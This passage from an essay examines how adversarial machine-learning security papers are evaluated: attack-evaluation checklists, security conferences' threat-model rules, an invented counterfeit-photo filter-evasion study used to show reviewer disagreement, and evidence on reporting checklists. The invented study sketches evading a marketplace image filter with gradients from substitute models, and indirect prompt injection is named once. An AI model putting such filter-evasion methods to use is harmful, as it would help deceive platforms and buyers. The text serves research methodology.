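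One of the special-case items corrects a mistake that can make a defence look much better than it is. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 40 of 100 images, and another fools it on the next 40. The model's accuracy is 60% under either attack, so a paper that reports the worse of the two results will give 60%. But an attacker can try both attacks on every image and will succeed on 80 of them. If $f(x,a)$ is 1 when the model classifies image $x$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 when it does not, the correct figure for $n$ images is

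$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} f(x,a),$$

which is 20% here.

Releasing code, which is an item on the checklist, saves evaluators a great deal of work. According to the checklist, the team that re-tested the 2018 image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Tramèr and colleagues got the code for all thirteen defences they re-tested, either from public releases or on request, and studied it for weaknesses.

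The checklist and Apruzzese and colleagues give different advice on attackers who do not know that a defence exists, but the two positions are compatible. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such attackers. In the checklist, they ask researchers to stop citing earlier work by Carlini and Wagner in support of the practice, which that work used to show that some defences failed even against these attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues praise FlowLens partly because its designers tested it against such attackers. These tests show little about whether a defence is sound, but they help a company estimate how many of today's attacks the defence would stop.

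Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and the defence by Mądry and colleagues failed to, though it was among the strongest of its time. A defence could also pass every test of rigour even if the attacker it was tested against does not exist.

### What conferences require

For its August 2027 meeting, USENIX Security asks that every paper on the security or privacy of machine learning include a threat model covering the attackers, the threat surfaces (the parts of the system they can target), and the attack's generality and practicality. A paper on robustness must involve someone who deliberately interferes with the system, so work on random noise is out of scope. The organisers reject out-of-scope papers without review (desk rejection).

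USENIX Security's rules for its 2026 meeting were nearly identical. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2024) for the 2025 meeting had listed machine learning as a topic with no special conditions.

The rules on code changed over the same period. In 2025, authors had to provide code and data after acceptance or explain why they could not. From 2026, they had to do so at submission, so reviewers could examine them before deciding. USENIX Security's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) keeps this rule for 2027 but gives authors three extra days to upload.

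The other conferences in the table are the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), and the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Their rules come from CCS's *Call for Papers*, S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, NDSS's 2027 call, and SaTML's *Call For Papers*.

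| Conference | What it asks of these papers | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | A threat model with four parts | Code and data, or an explanation, at submission |
| CCS 2026 | The same four parts, with a threat model that is plausible in practice | Authors may argue in writing that they need no threat model |
| S&P 2026 | If theoretical, a convincing case for relevance to practice | The committee's concerns appear with each accepted paper |
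| NDSS 2027 | A clear relation to real systems | Possible desk rejection if the main contribution is to machine learning |
| SaTML 2025 | Relevance, novelty, good execution and presentation | Position papers are welcome |

CCS has the strictest wording. It calls for threat models that "could occur in practice" and excludes "unrealistic assumptions or unlikely scenarios". It also requires the experiments to match the threat model, so authors who describe bank fraud in the introduction cannot test something unrelated.

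Other parts of the CCS rules could work against realism. CCS asks authors to show that an attack generalises across models, which is difficult for someone who has tested only one company's product. It also excludes collections of "trial-and-error probes", although many phishers may work by trial and error. Researchers could still study these methods, but they would have to test them more systematically than phishers do.

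SaTML is the conference founded for this field. Papernot (2022) announced in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* that it would cover theoretical and practical understanding of the weaknesses of ML systems. The conference does not require papers to include a threat model, perhaps because it also publishes theory and work on topics such as fairness, which may involve no attacker.

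The large machine-learning conferences ask even less about attackers. NeurIPS makes authors complete a checklist on topics including limitations, statistical significance, computing resources and societal impact. In the 2025 checklist, NeurIPS included no question about threat models, though it did ask authors to point out strong assumptions. Researchers whose attackers are too implausible for CCS can therefore send the same paper to NeurIPS, so strict rules at security conferences may move some unrealistic papers elsewhere instead of improving them. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for ACM ASIACCS discourages submissions that focus mainly on machine learning, which could have the same effect.

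### Reviewing an invented paper

An invented example shows how these standards work together. Researchers want to know whether a seller of counterfeit handbags could get past an online marketplace's image filter. They train three substitute models and use the models' gradients to make small changes to product photographs. They post 40 altered photographs on the real marketplace. After ten minutes, 14 are still up, and the researchers take them down. They also post 40 photographs in which a strap covers part of the brand's logo, of which 12 stay up, and 40 unaltered photographs, of which 4 stay up.

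| Question | What the paper reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker, and what is the goal? | A counterfeiter who wants listings to stay up | Met |
| What does the attacker know about each component? | Limited knowledge of the filter; zero of account checks and human review | Met |
| What access does the attacker have? | 120 listings from 24 accounts, with no scores | Met |
| Did the researchers test the whole system? | Yes, but only for ten minutes per listing | Disputed |
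| Is the attack general? | Three substitute models but one marketplace | Disputed |
| Is it practical? | It worked slightly more often than covering the logo | Disputed |
| What does it cost? | 120 hours of work; no estimate for the marketplace | Partly met |
| Are the tests rigorous? | Full settings, and a check on a defence known to be broken | Met |
| Can others inspect the work? | Code released; altered photographs only for reviewers | Met |

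Two honest reviewers could disagree about practicality. Anna points out that a difference of 14 against 12 could easily be chance, because the gap is 5 percentage points and the margin of error is about 20 points in either direction. She also argues that a counterfeiter would cover the logo instead, so the paper has not described a practical new threat. Ben replies that buyers may avoid a bag whose logo they cannot see, while the small changes leave the photograph attractive. Software could also alter thousands of photographs once someone had done the initial work. The paper did not measure sales, so it cannot settle the question.

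They also disagree about generality. Anna suspects that the attack exploits a quirk of this marketplace's filter. Ben thinks a result from one real product is worth more than results from ten laboratory models, and he doubts that a second marketplace would have tolerated the test.

On the ten-minute limit, Anna argues that human reviewers might have removed the 14 listings an hour later. Ben answers that leaving them up would have risked deceiving buyers. USENIX Security's 2026 ethics guidelines support his concern. Under them, researchers who test live services without consent should minimise harm, for example by making experiments smaller. The organisers of the *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* likewise ask, in their 2027 call, how researchers limited harm to live systems they do not own. Conferences therefore ask for realistic tests but also give researchers good reasons to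 keep them short.

The checklist does not settle whether to accept the paper, but it makes the disagreement more precise. Without it, Anna might have written only that the threat model was unrealistic, and the authors would not have known that measuring sales might change her mind.

### Objections and replies

Authors can satisfy a rule about threat models without changing their research, for example by spending an afternoon adding a paragraph about a plausible attacker to a finished paper. CCS's requirement that experiments match the threat model addresses this problem well, provided that reviewers check the match. They could ask whether any experiment would have come out differently if the attacker had known less or made fewer queries, since otherwise the threat model had no effect on the work.

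A second worry is that plausibility rules will exclude early warnings, since an attack may look unlikely only because the product that would make it profitable does not exist yet. Some early warnings would pass anyway. In the first paper on indirect prompt injection, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attack on Bing Chat before criminals had much use for it. The rules are more likely to exclude abstract discoveries. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues could not have named a criminal who needed imperceptible changes to photographs, yet their paper set the field's direction for years.

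Reviewers of such papers could ask authors to state what would have to change for the attack to become practical, such as agents gaining control of payments. Others could later check whether that change had happened. CCS's written exemption also allows work without a threat model, but not purely theoretical papers that offer no practical insight into security. Authors who present their work as science and make no security claim, as Rando and colleagues recommend, may find a machine-learning conference more suitable.

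Reviewers also have to judge practicality without knowing how closed products work. One may reject a realistic attack by imagining a safeguard the company never built, and another may accept an attack that a hidden safeguard would stop. NDSS asks its reviewers to separate their opinions from demonstrable technical weaknesses, which would help here. A reviewer who suspects a safeguard could name it and ask how the results would change if it existed. Authors can then test a simple version of it instead of having to prove how a secret product works.

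People who work for large companies can test their employers' systems, so realism rules may favour them. Anonymous review offers outsiders little protection, because a paper that describes the inside of Gmail or Facebook reveals roughly who wrote it. Rules on sharing code disadvantage employees, who often cannot release theirs, but conferences accept confidentiality as an excuse. Reviewers could reduce employees' advantage by accepting a replica based on what is publicly known about a product, such as a small version of Facebook's four layers. Outsiders would then depend on companies to publish descriptions of their systems.

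Some organisers want more contributions from industry. *One week left to submit to the first round* (Cazzaro, 2026) invites practitioners to RAISE, a new workshop that asks for realistic threat models and welcomes experience reports and negative results. Such reports could give outsiders the information they lack. However, a workshop paper usually brings less prestige than a major conference paper, so academics who need prestigious publications may not submit.

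### Whether checklists change papers

Adversarial machine learning has one discouraging precedent. Adaptive attacks are the main requirement of the 2019 checklist, and within a year nearly all defence papers included them, although the trend had begun earlier. But when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested defences, they found that researchers had adopted adaptive attacks in name much faster than they had learned to do them well.

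Machine-learning conferences have had more success with a simpler request, asking authors to share their code. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that encouraged code sharing. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. Because the checklist and the policy were introduced together, their separate effects are unknown. Code sharing was also becoming more common at security conferences around the same time.

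Medicine has studied reporting checklists for longer than machine learning has. The CONSORT checklist for clinical trial reports includes items such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. In 2012 Lucy Turner and colleagues reviewed 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. On 25 of 27 measures, reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The evaluations were not experiments, so the journals that endorsed CONSORT may have been more careful to begin with.

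In a randomised experiment published in 2019, Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues assigned nearly 1,700 animal research papers at the journal PLOS ONE either to the usual process or to one that also required authors to complete a reporting checklist called ARRIVE. No paper in either group fully complied with the ARRIVE guidelines. The researchers concluded that asking for a completed checklist was not enough to ensure compliance, and suggested stricter editorial policies or a focus on a few important items.

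A study of Nature's journals was more encouraging. In 2013 the journals introduced a compulsory checklist for life-science papers. Malcolm Macleod and colleagues checked whether papers on live animals reported four basic safeguards against bias, such as random assignment and blinding. Before the checklist, none of about 200 papers reported all the safeguards that applied to them. Afterwards about one in six did, while the share in comparable journals stayed below 1%.

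These studies measured whether authors reported something, which is easier to change than how they do their research. Requiring authors to report the number of queries will probably make more of them do so. It may not lead to more attacks that need few queries, although readers could at least identify the ones that do. Short, factual questions are therefore safer for a compulsory checklist than a general demand for practicality, which authors can meet by confidently asserting that their attack is practical.

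USENIX Security added its four-part requirement between its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Researchers could therefore check whether the experiments in accepted papers changed along with the threat models, using NDSS, which has no such requirement, for comparison.

The concerns that S&P publishes with its accepted papers are another source of evidence. Researchers could count how often the concern is an implausible attacker and how often it is an attack that is too weak, although the count would miss rejected papers and concerns that authors resolved before publication.
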